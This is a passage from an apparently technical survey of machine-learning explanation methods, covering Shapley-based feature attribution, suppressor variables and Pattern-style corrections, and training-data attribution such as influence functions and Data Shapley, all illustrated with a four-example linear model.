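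One of the frequently cited uniqueness results needed correction. Lundberg and Lee claimed that three properties single out the Shapley value without assuming symmetry, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. Their method adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the rise it causes. It satisfies all three properties, but for x₁x₂x₃ it gives the last feature all the credit. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, proves a corrected theorem that adds a restricted form of symmetry. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), which calls symmetry "anonymity", sets out the usual textbook version with the first four axioms in the table.

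The theorem is sound, but it gives a unique answer only for a given value function v, and a classifier doesn't come with one. A classifier needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what its score is when some features are absent.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

Three methods are common for scoring an input when some of its features are treated as absent. The simplest replaces the absent features with their values in a fixed baseline. The marginal version, also called interventional, replaces them with values drawn from the data, regardless of the present features, and averages the scores. The conditional version, also called observational, averages the score only over cases in the data that match the input on the present features.

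For the input (0, 1) in the four-example model, whose score is x₁ + x₂, these choices give:

| What stands for an absent feature | v(∅) | v({x₁}) | v({x₂}) | v({x₁, x₂}) | Shares of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Its value in D, (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Its value in C, (−2, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Average over all four examples (marginal) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
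| Average over the matching examples (conditional) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same shares as the first three rows when it uses those baselines, since the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. The rows for C and D reproduce the two contrasts from the first section, where the answer was x₁ for C and x₂ for D. A baseline is in effect a contrast, stated as an input. For someone refused a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, since the applicant cannot change it. Age then gets a share of zero, and the whole difference is divided among features the applicant can change.

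In a linear model, a feature's marginal share is its weight times its distance from its average. Here x₁ is at its average, 0, so its share is 0. In the conditional version, if we know only that x₂ is 1, the input could be A or C, which score 1 and −1, so the expected score stays at 0. It also stays at 0 if we know only that x₁ is 0, because the input could then be A or D. Knowing both values raises the expected score to 1, so each feature gets half.

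### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed for years about which of these two versions is right. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk, because the marginal one evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. In the four-example model, for instance, the marginal version finds v({x₂}) by combining x₂ = 1 with every x₁ in the table, including the 2 from B. The resulting input, (2, 1), scores 3 but matches no case in the data.

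The conditional version has the opposite fault and can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to be explained. Its marginal share was zero, but it received a conditional share because it correlates with the other features. Chen and colleagues think this could help to detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that it might lead someone auditing a model for fairness to conclude wrongly that the model uses a feature it ignores.

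Chen and colleagues hold that the right version depends on what we want to learn. They recommend marginal shares, which are "true to the model", for learning about the model itself, and conditional shares, which are "true to the data", for using the model to learn about the world. They offer an experiment for each case. In the first, they took a model that predicted loan defaults and set hypothetical applicants' features to the average one by one, starting with the largest share. Predicted risk fell much faster when marginal shares determined the order. This isn't strong evidence, because in a linear model setting a feature to its average changes the score by exactly its marginal share, so the experiment measured the same quantity that had determined the order.

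The second, more informative experiment used real gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. It used a type of model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional shares recovered more of the 40. However, training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes had a similar effect without conditional shares, so the advantage depended partly on the choice of model.

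For (0, 1), the "true to the model" attributions are 0 and 1, and the "true to the data" attributions are 0.5 and 0.5. The name "true to the data" may mislead, since x₂ gets half the credit even though it is a suppressor and carries no information about the target by itself. The conditional version still averages the model's score, and uses the data only to work out which inputs go together.

A third proposal makes the answer depend on why the features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines v(S) as the expected score after setting the features in S to their values and letting the other features change in response. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, setting one doesn't affect the other, and the result equals the marginal version, whereas it equals the conditional version if each influences the other. This seems a good answer when the causes are known,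 but for most datasets they aren't.

Conditional shares are also hard to compute. If every value in an input is unique in the data, then knowing any one feature identifies the case, and all features get equal shares whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. One can instead average over similar cases, but then the shares depend on how similar the cases must be. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but notes that the distribution it needs is typically unknown and must be approximated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional estimand (the exact quantity a method is meant to estimate), then simplified the computation by assuming independent features, which gives the marginal version. As a result, the numbers people got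 were often marginal.

### An impossibility theorem

People use shares to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

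Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as whether its score rises or falls with a certain feature. The user sees only the shares and decides by any rule, possibly a random one. The rule has one success rate for models that behave in the first way and another for models that behave in the second, each measured on the model of that kind where the rule does worst. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which the user could achieve by tossing a coin.

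It rests on three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's share is what it would be if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values both qualify.
- The feature varies continuously near the input, and the baseline, or some part of the baseline distribution, lies outside the region the user is asking about.
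- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with any straight-line continuation further away. Networks of rectified linear units of moderate size can do this.

The proof relies on being able to change the model's score between the region and the baseline. Suppose a model has one feature, the input is at 0, the baseline is at 3, and a user asks about the region from −1 to 1. Let the first model's score equal x in that region and then fall steadily from 1 to 0 between x = 1 and x = 3. Let the second model's score be the negative of the first. Both score 0 at the input and at the baseline, so completeness gives the feature a share of 0 in both models, even though the first score rises with x at the input and the second falls. Changing the slope outside the region can produce any other share. Linearity extends the argument to many features,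 because we can build the score as a sum and adjust each term separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to algorithmic recourse and to spurious features. In recourse, someone wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to improve the output. With spurious features, the question is whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The plain gradient satisfies neither completeness nor any axiom about baselines, but it does show how sensitive the output is to small enough changes in a feature.

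A worst case needn't be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on ten trained networks for each of eight datasets. They found the true answers by varying single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five datasets with tabular features. No method worked well on the three image datasets, but the features there were single pixels, which few people want to know about.

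Another reply is to restrict the class of models. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where dividing a feature's share by its distance from the baseline recovers its weight. But this fails when the feature is at its baseline, as x₁ is in (0, 1), because its share is then 0 whatever its weight. Limiting how steep the model may be doesn't help, since the proof still works with gentle slopes. It is better to choose the baseline to suit the question. If the baseline differs from the input in only one feature, completeness makes that feature's share exactly equal to the change in score, though the method is then only evaluating the model at a second point.

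That is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Once the task is definite, one can evaluate the model at many nearby points and look. To find out whether a feature matters, pick n random values within a distance δ and see if the score changes. If the score can change by at most L per unit and does somewhere change by ε, they put the chance of noticing at

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the score, five evaluations give a 92% chance. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate roughly 20,000 for the ten pixels of a watermark. This also requires knowing L. The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values, though they expect a similar result.

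A share divides up the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and the theorem doesn't affect that division. Defenders can fairly say that shares were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. This defense preserves the definition, but it gives up many of the uses people have made of shares.

### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

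Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that Shapley values can also fail at ranking features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, restate the case with a model that has two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ alone guarantees the output and fixing x₂ alone does not, so {x₁} is the only minimal set that guarantees it. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such minimal set, so x₂ is irrelevant.

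With all four inputs equally likely, the expected output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if we know x₁, 1.25 if we know x₂, and 1 if we know both. So

- φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0
- φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that settles the output, x₁, gets a score of zero, and the other feature gets all the credit. The marginal and conditional versions of the score agree here because the features are independent. Setting x₁ = 1 fixes the output itself, so the scores can't be reflecting variation in the output that the label hides. Létoffé and colleagues describe a similar case with a continuous function, so abrupt jumps don't explain the result either.

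The figures violate none of the axioms. The dummy axiom gives zero to features that never matter, but a feature that matters can also get zero, as x₁ does. Nor does the axiom require a zero for x₂, which matters when x₁ is 0. The share for x₁ is zero because learning x₁ first raises the expected output by as much as learning it second lowers it. The figures correctly explain how the expected output got from 0.75 to 1. They are wrong only as a ranking of what the output depends on at (1, 1), although many people read them that way.

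Some defenders point instead to SHAP's record. One paper, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, cites SHAP's demonstrated effectiveness, discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Their call for reassessment may go too far, since a constructed example shows that an error is possible but not how often it happens.

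*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the trouble to the value function, not the Shapley value itself. The proposed repair sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the small model, this gives x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 0. More generally, a feature then gets a share of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper from database research, also suggests replacing the averaged score with other measures derived from the Shapley value.

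Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring how closely the tools' top five features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation". Average agreement was 0 for handwritten digits and below 0.25 on five other datasets, but it was 0.84 on the small iris dataset and 0.7 on another. nuSHAP checked guarantees only against the inputs that SHAP had sampled, so they may not hold for other inputs. The results show that the two definitions often give different rankings in practice, but not which ranking serves people better.

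In the four-example model, the repaired shares of (0, 1) are 0.5 and 0.5, because it takes both features to guarantee its label. These happen to equal its conditional shares. In example B, x₁ alone guarantees the label, so the repaired shares are 1 and 0, while the marginal shares are 2 and −1. Repaired shares add up to 1 whatever the score is, so they cannot show that x₂ lowered B's score by 1, and they would not break down the customer's extra 300 either.

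## Explanation as what the features tell about the target

For the input (0, 1), the marginal shares gave x₂ all the credit and the conditional shares gave it half, although x₂ carries no information about the target. Haufe and colleagues object that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing the distribution of its training data and the causal relations behind it. Weights of (1, 1) don't show whether each feature supplies its own evidence or one removes noise from the other.

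*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose after breakfast. In its simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 125 on an empty stomach suggests diabetes, but after 100 grams of carbohydrate it is what a healthy patient would have. For a given reading, a good model therefore lowers its diabetes score as breakfast gets larger. Breakfast gets a negative attribution because it is a suppressor, a feature the model uses to correct the glucose reading, but someone who sees that attribution might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

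### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose the *statistical association property* as a minimum requirement for feature attribution methods. A method has this property if every feature to which it gives significant importance is statistically associated with the target. A feature is associated with the target if learning the feature's value can change the probabilities of the target's values.

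They argue that the usual reasons for wanting explanations depend on this property. A radiologist who sees a model highlight something unrelated to cancer may reject the model, even if the model only uses it to correct for noise. A scientist looking for the genes behind a disease would waste time on a suppressor, and a doctor who changed one would not affect the patient's condition.

The property is only a necessary condition, since a method that gives every feature zero importance has it. The property also excludes very little when associations are weak but real. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and they concede that it is then unclear how much importance a suppressor should get.

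### Why the best model needs a feature that predicts nothing

Wilming and colleagues study a problem with two features. The target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = y + n₁, x₂ = n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. Since x₂ is pure noise, it is independent of y. But if c isn't zero, x₂ helps to estimate the noise in x₁. The best estimate of n₁ is (cs₁/s₂)x₂, and subtracting it gives

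x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂ = y + remaining noise

The remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²) instead of s₁² and is independent of x₂, so x₂ can't reduce it further. The optimal weights are therefore 1 and −cs₁/s₂, up to a common scale. The textbook formula for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ gives the same weights. It multiplies Σ⁻¹ by the difference between the class means, here (2, 0), which gives a vector proportional to (s₂², −cs₁s₂).

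The suppressor, x₂, can even get a larger weight than x₁. With c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, its weight is about twice as large, so someone who looked only at the top-ranked feature would see only the suppressor. Using x₂ does improve the model, raising its accuracy from 84% to 95%.

The four-example model is an instance of a simpler case that Haufe and colleagues describe, in which x₁ = y − x₂ and x₂ is independent of y. The model needs x₂ to tell A from D, which have the same x₁. But the trained model's score equals the target, so the score is also independent of x₂. Haufe and colleagues think such cases cast doubt on the notion of a model "using" a feature.

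### Which methods fail, and why

Wilming and colleagues worked out what many popular methods return for the noise problem. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, and LIME approximates them, so both give x₂ importance. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values multiply each weight by the feature's distance from a reference value. Reaching the nearest counterfactual means moving at right angles to the decision boundary, which changes every feature with a nonzero weight. None of these methods accounts for how the features vary together, so none can distinguish a weight that cancels noise from one that adds evidence.

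Conditional Shapley values take the dependence between features into account, but they fail for a different reason. In the breakfast example, the glucose reading is a *collider*, a variable with two separate causes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but fixing their common effect makes them dependent, so among patients with a reading of 125, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. A conditional Shapley value includes the effect of learning about breakfast when the reading is already known, so it gives breakfast credit for this dependence.

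The methods that passed use the data to relate the score to one feature at a time. One of them, the feature importance ranking measure, computes how much the average score varies with a feature's value. In both the noise problem and the four-example model, the average score is the same for every value of x₂.

### Pattern, PatternGAM and PatternLocal

Haufe and other co-workers introduced the Pattern method in 2014 for brain imaging. A classifier goes from features to a score, and Pattern goes the other way, asking how each feature varies with the score:

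aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, score) / Var(score)

In the four-example model, all the averages are zero and the scores of A, B, C and D are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so their variance is 1. This gives

- a₁ = (0 × 1 + 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + 0 × (−1)) / 4 = 1
- a₂ = (1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1)) / 4 = 0

The Pattern answer is (1, 0), which leaves the suppressor out.

This depends on the model cancelling the noise completely. After three training steps, the weights of the four-example model were 0.625 and 0.375, and Pattern gives 1.93 for x₁ and −0.55 for x₂. x₂ gets a nonzero value despite being independent of the target, because the score isn't yet independent of x₂. Comparing the features with the target instead would avoid this, but *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) objects that it would explain the task and not the model.

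PatternGAM extends the idea to generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes a surface for a pair of features. A suppressor can have a steep curve, so the curves don't reliably show how each feature relates to the target, though people often read them that way. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) rescale each curve using a logistic regression on that curve alone, so a curve that predicts nothing by itself becomes flat. In a model of hospital mortality, they found one feature that was uninformative by itself and another that was somewhat informative but that the model used in the opposite direction.

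PatternLocal, which is meant for networks, first fits a linear approximation to the network near the input, as LIME does. It then applies the Pattern formula to the approximation's output on the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input. This requires enough training data near the input, and features that mean the same thing in every example. Gjølbye and colleagues think this is reasonable for standardised medical scans but doubtful for ordinary photographs. On synthetic images with known answers, PatternLocal usually did better than other methods. But when the shapes' positions varied and the background noise was correlated, edge detectors, which don't use the network, did as well or better.

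Their own illustration shows that the property is awkward for nonlinear models. The target is the sign of s₁ × s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are hidden signals. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is a disturbance. LIME gives importance to x₃, while PatternLocal gives it almost none. (The proof that it gives exactly none assumes that nearby examples have the same covariances as the whole dataset.) But x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the target too, because the sign of one signal doesn't help predict the target without the sign of the other. PatternLocal gives them importance, which seems right but violates the property as stated.

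### Features that matter only together

The same difficulty arises with two features that are each +1 or −1 at random and a target equal to their product. Neither feature is associated with the target by itself, but together they determine it. The property requires giving both features zero importance, which can't be a good explanation of why a model that multiplies them gave its label. Martin and Haufe accept this point and conclude that testing features one at a time is not enough.

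It affects (0, 1) as well. Among the examples with x₁ = 0, one has target +1 and one has −1, and the same is true of those with x₂ = 1, so neither value alone is informative about this input's target. Pattern's preference for x₁ describes the dataset as a whole, not this prediction.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley is meant to include joint effects without crediting suppressors. It applies the Shapley formula to the expected target instead of the score, and *sets* the other features to their values instead of observing them. When a variable is set, its usual causes no longer affect it, so setting a collider doesn't make its causes dependent.

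Suppose that in the four-example model the target and x₂ are separate causes of x₁. If we set x₁ to 0, learning that x₂ is 1 doesn't change the expected target, so x₂ gets a share of 0. If we set x₂ to 1, learning that x₁ is 0 raises the expected target from 0 to 1. Learning x₁ with nothing else known doesn't change the expected target, so x₁ gets the average of 0 and 1, or 0.5. The shares no longer add up to the score, but x₂ gets no credit and x₁'s share still includes the joint effect of the two features.

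The same four rows also fit a different causal story, in which x₂ lowers x₁ and both cause the target. Then x₂ still influences the target when we set x₁ to 0, and cc-Shapley gives each feature 0.5. The data and the trained model are the same in both stories, and only the causal relations differ. This strongly supports the claim that interpretation needs causal knowledge, but that need also makes the method hard to use. Martin and Haufe concede that finding the causal graph often takes expert knowledge, and that individual pixels don't have the fixed meaning such a graph requires.

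| Method | Answer for (0, 1): x₁ and x₂ | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | the model |
| Marginal Shapley | 0 and 1 | the model and each feature's distribution |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.5 and 0.5 | the model and the features' joint distribution |
| Pattern | 1 and 0 | the model and the features' joint distribution |
| Association of each value with the target | 0 and 0 | features and targets |
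| cc-Shapley, x₁ an effect of the target | 0.5 and 0 | features, targets and causal graph |
| cc-Shapley, x₁ a cause of the target | 0.5 and 0.5 | features, targets and causal graph |

The last three rows don't involve the trained model. They would be the same for any model trained on these data, including one that got (0, 1) wrong, so they can at best explain why +1 is the right answer.

### When a protected attribute gets a high attribution

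Suppose the four-example model is used in hiring. Let x₂ be an applicant's sex, x₁ a test score, and the target y whether the person would do the job well. Since x₁ = y − x₂, the test understates the ability of one sex by a point and overstates that of the other by the same amount. The model corrects for this by adding x₂ back.

An auditor who sees that sex gets all the credit for an applicant's score may tell the firm to remove that attribute. The best linear score without it is x₁/2. This changes the average scores of the two sexes from 0 for both to −0.5 and 0.5, so removing the attribute creates the difference between the sexes that the auditor wanted to prevent.

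But the same weights could have come from data in which sex is independent of test results and predicts the recorded target, perhaps because past managers rated one sex more favourably. The model would then be exploiting sex. The gradient and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero are the same in both cases. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a high attribution for a protected attribute can't show whether the model exploits it or cancels it. Pattern can help distinguish the two cases, since it gives sex a value of zero in the first and a positive value in the second.

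The model may still treat applicants unfairly even though Pattern gives x₂ zero importance. Applicants A and D have the same test result and differ only in sex, and the model accepts A and rejects D. If sex must not affect how the firm treats two people with the same result, the model breaks that rule, even if there is a good reason for using sex. To enforce the rule, an auditor needs a method that gives x₂ importance.

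### The case for crediting x₂

The model does compute with x₂. For (0, 1), x₂ supplies the whole score, and changing it to −1 changes the label, so an explanation of this label that omits x₂ is incomplete. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also base their preference for the marginal version on causation, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Haufe and colleagues. They treat dropping a feature as an intervention on the model's input, so x₂ gets full credit.

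If the instrument that measures x₂ gets stuck at 1, the model receives D as (0, 1) and wrongly labels it +1. An engineer who read the Pattern answer of (1, 0) would have no reason to check that instrument. Haufe and colleagues say that model diagnostics require the statistical association property, but for this kind of diagnosis the property rules out the right answer. Their argument is much stronger for scientific discovery, where nobody wants to know about x₂ for its own sake.

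How often suppressors distort explanations in practice is also uncertain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that various methods failed to reject them in simulations, but that the practical effect is hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

Much of the dispute is about what it means to change x₂. If we edit only the number x₂, (0, 1) becomes (0, −1), and the label changes to −1. If instead we change whatever x₂ measures, and x₁ responds as it does in the data, then x₁ rises to 2. The input becomes (2, −1), which is example B, and the label stays +1. Haufe and colleagues mean this second kind of change when they say that the model is invariant to x₂, while Janzing and colleagues mean the first. Both are right about the model. Calling a feature "important" doesn't specify which kind of change is meant, but we need the first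 to learn what the function does with its inputs and the second to learn about patients or applicants from the model.

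## Explanation as the training examples responsible

Another way to explain why a model gave an input its label is to name the training examples responsible. The definitions so far either take the weights of the four-example model as given or leave the model out. But the weights are (1, 1) only because gradient descent fitted them to A, B, C and D. Other examples could have led to other weights, and so to another label for (0, 1).

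Identifying the training examples responsible for a label can also be useful in practice. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, mention paying people for creative work that ended up in training data, and detecting plagiarism. An engineer who knows which examples led to a bad label can also correct or remove them.

An example is responsible for a label only if it affected that label, so being similar to the input isn't enough. A is an obvious candidate for (0, 1) because it has the same features, but a copy of A that arrived after training would be just as similar and would have had no effect on the label.

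### Influence and its specification

The first section introduced the definition of influence that Li and colleagues use. In symbols, for an input q and a training example k, it is

E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

Here θ is the actual model's parameters, θₖ is the parameters that treating the example differently would have led to, and E stands for an average over chance. A complete specification has three parts:

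- the behaviour B, such as the label, the score or the loss
- the intervention on the example, such as removing it, giving it more weight or reversing its target
- the counterfactual training process, such as retraining from scratch or taking one more step from the trained model

People usually care about the label, but it jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. Most methods therefore use a smoother substitute, by default the loss.

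The third part can involve further choices that are easy to miss. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose later data depend on what they have already learned. Changing an early example also changes later ones, so one has to decide whether to count that effect.

### The influence function

Retraining a large network once per example is far too expensive. The influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimates the effect from the trained model alone. It asks how the behaviour would respond to a tiny increase in one example's weight, and the derivation needs only the fact that training ended at a minimum of the loss:

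1. Let L(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, with its minimum at θ*. The gradient there is zero: ∇L(θ*) = 0.
2. Add an extra weight ε to the loss ℓₖ of example k. The minimum moves to some θ(ε), where ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*, the result is H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓₖ(θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ*).
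4. By the chain rule, the behaviour changes at the rate −∇B(q; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ*).

Removing the example amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so multiplying the rate by −1/n gives an estimate of the effect of removal.

The last factor, ∇ℓₖ, is the gradient of the example's own loss. For squared loss it equals the example's error times its features, so an example that the model fits exactly has no influence, and badly fitted examples tend to have a lot. Influence functions are therefore good at finding mislabelled data, but they can also return the same few outliers for many different inputs.

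Inverting H takes on the order of p³ operations for a model with p parameters. According to the textbook chapter *Interpreting output of Deep Nets*, Koh and Liang avoided this by writing the inverse as a series, H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, which converges if H is suitably scaled. Each further term requires only the product of H with a vector, which one can compute without computing H in full.

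Deep networks pose a more serious problem, because their training rarely ends at a proper minimum and H may have no inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant to its diagonal. The resulting estimate often differs from the effect of retraining without the example, but Bae and co-workers found in 2022 that it tracks a different quantity. This is roughly how the output would change if one trained the network a little further to alter its loss on the example, while penalising changes to its other outputs and its parameters.

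### The label of (0, 1)

In the four-example model, removing any one example and retraining gives the same weights. Without A, for instance, D still requires w₂ = 1, and B then requires w₁ = 1. Leave-one-out influence, which measures the effect of such a removal, is therefore zero for all four examples. The influence function is also zero for all four, because the model fits every example exactly.

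Yet the label does depend on the data. If we remove both A and D, the remaining examples B and C both require 2w₁ − w₂ = 1, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at (0.4, −0.2), so the score of (0, 1) is −0.2 and its label is −1. (Removing an example here means giving it zero weight in an average that still divides by four. If we averaged over B and C alone, a step of half the gradient would overshoot and training would never settle.)

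Any selection from the four examples that includes A or D leads to the label +1, so either one is enough, as with the two features of the either-or classifier in the section on guarantees. A and D together are the only minimal set whose removal flips the label, as the hitting-set argument in that section predicts.

The flip also depends on where training starts. If gradient descent had started at (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), training on B and C would have ended at (0.8, 0.6), with a score of 0.6 and the label +1. So the label depends on A and D under this training procedure, but not under every procedure that would have produced the same model from all four examples.

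### Other interventions and other training processes

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, handles such redundancy by applying the Shapley formula to training examples. The value v(S) is now the behaviour of a model trained only on the examples in S. For (0, 1), v(S) is 1 if S contains A or D, −0.2 if it contains only B, only C or both, and 0 if S is empty. When A joins first it raises the score by 1, and when it joins after B or C but before D it raises it by 1.2. If D is already there, A adds nothing. Over all orders these average out as

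0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.55

for A, and D gets the same. B and C get −0.05 each, because a quarter of the time they come first and lower the score by 0.2. The four values add up to the score.

*Interpreting output of Deep Nets* objects that adding examples in random order seems to have no meaning for a dataset. The order makes more sense in the chapter's own example, where the training examples come from different contributors and the question is how to pay them. When used to explain one label, Data Shapley gives a lot of weight to models that nobody would have trained, including models trained on a single example. It also needs so many training runs that even estimating it by sampling takes a lot of compute for large datasets.

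Trajectory methods such as TracIn add up each example's contribution at each step of the actual training run. In the four-example model's first step, A and D each push w₂ up by 0.125 and B and C each push it down by the same amount, so it stays at 0. By the second step the model fits B and C exactly, so they contribute nothing and w₂ rises to 0.25. Over the whole run, A and D each contribute 0.75 to the score, and B and C each contribute −0.25. These figures describe how the score came about, but they don't predict what would have happened without A, since D would have made up for its absence.

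*Datamodels* (Ilyas et al., 2022) trains many networks on random subsets of the training data. For a given input, it then fits a linear formula that predicts a network's output based on which examples the network was trained on. Each example's coefficient in the formula is its attribution. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the formulas predicted the average output of networks trained on new subsets almost perfectly, which is surprising because deep networks are far from linear.

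It works less well here. If a coin toss decides whether each example is present, the best linear formula gives A and D coefficients of 0.575 each, and B and C coefficients of −0.025 each. With A and D both removed, it predicts a score of 0.11, but the true score is −0.2, so it is wrong about the one interesting removal. A sum can't represent that either A or D is enough. Such redundancy may matter less in a large dataset, where each example usually changes the output only slightly.

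TRAK (2023) needs far fewer training runs than datamodels. It approximates influence from a few trained copies of the network by treating the network, near its trained parameters, as a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. Its method is therefore closer to the influence function than to datamodels, though like datamodels it tries to predict the outputs of retrained models.

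Even similarity fits the definition of influence. Li and colleagues show that the inner product of two inputs' features is, up to a constant, the effect of one small training step that raises the training example's score, whatever its target. This is a strange intervention for explaining a label because, for (0, 1), it treats C, whose target is −1, exactly like A.

In the table, the behaviour is always the score of (0, 1), and a positive number means that the example raised it.

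| Method | Intervention | Training process | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | remove the example | retrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence function | give it slightly more weight | move to the nearby minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data Shapley | add it to a random group of the others | retrain | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| Trajectory | count its part in each step | follow the actual run | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
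| Datamodel | include it by coin toss | retrain, then fit a linear formula | 0.575 | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0.575 |
| Relabelling | reverse its target | retrain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Similarity | raise its score, ignoring its target | take one step | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The relabelling row shows how much an example's measured influence depends on the intervention. As long as all four examples stay in the dataset, the score of (0, 1) is half of A's target minus half of D's. Reversing A's target therefore takes the score from 1 to 0, the boundary between the labels. Removing A has no effect, so leave-one-out would not help someone who suspects that A is mislabelled.

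### How much the specification matters in practice

Estimates of influence often disagree, and researchers have usually blamed approximation. Li and colleagues tested another explanation, that the methods estimate different quantities. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 clothing pictures from FashionMNIST. This model has a single best fit, so they could calculate the effect of most interventions very accurately. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence, changed one part of the specification, and ranked them again. They then ran a smaller version of the experiment with a small neural network on CIFAR-10. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

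| Part changed | Comparison | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss and soft margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | loss and hard margin | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | loss and score of the class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Intervention | removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Intervention | removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Process | one step and five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
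| Process | one step and the influence function's response | 0.04 | 0.06 |

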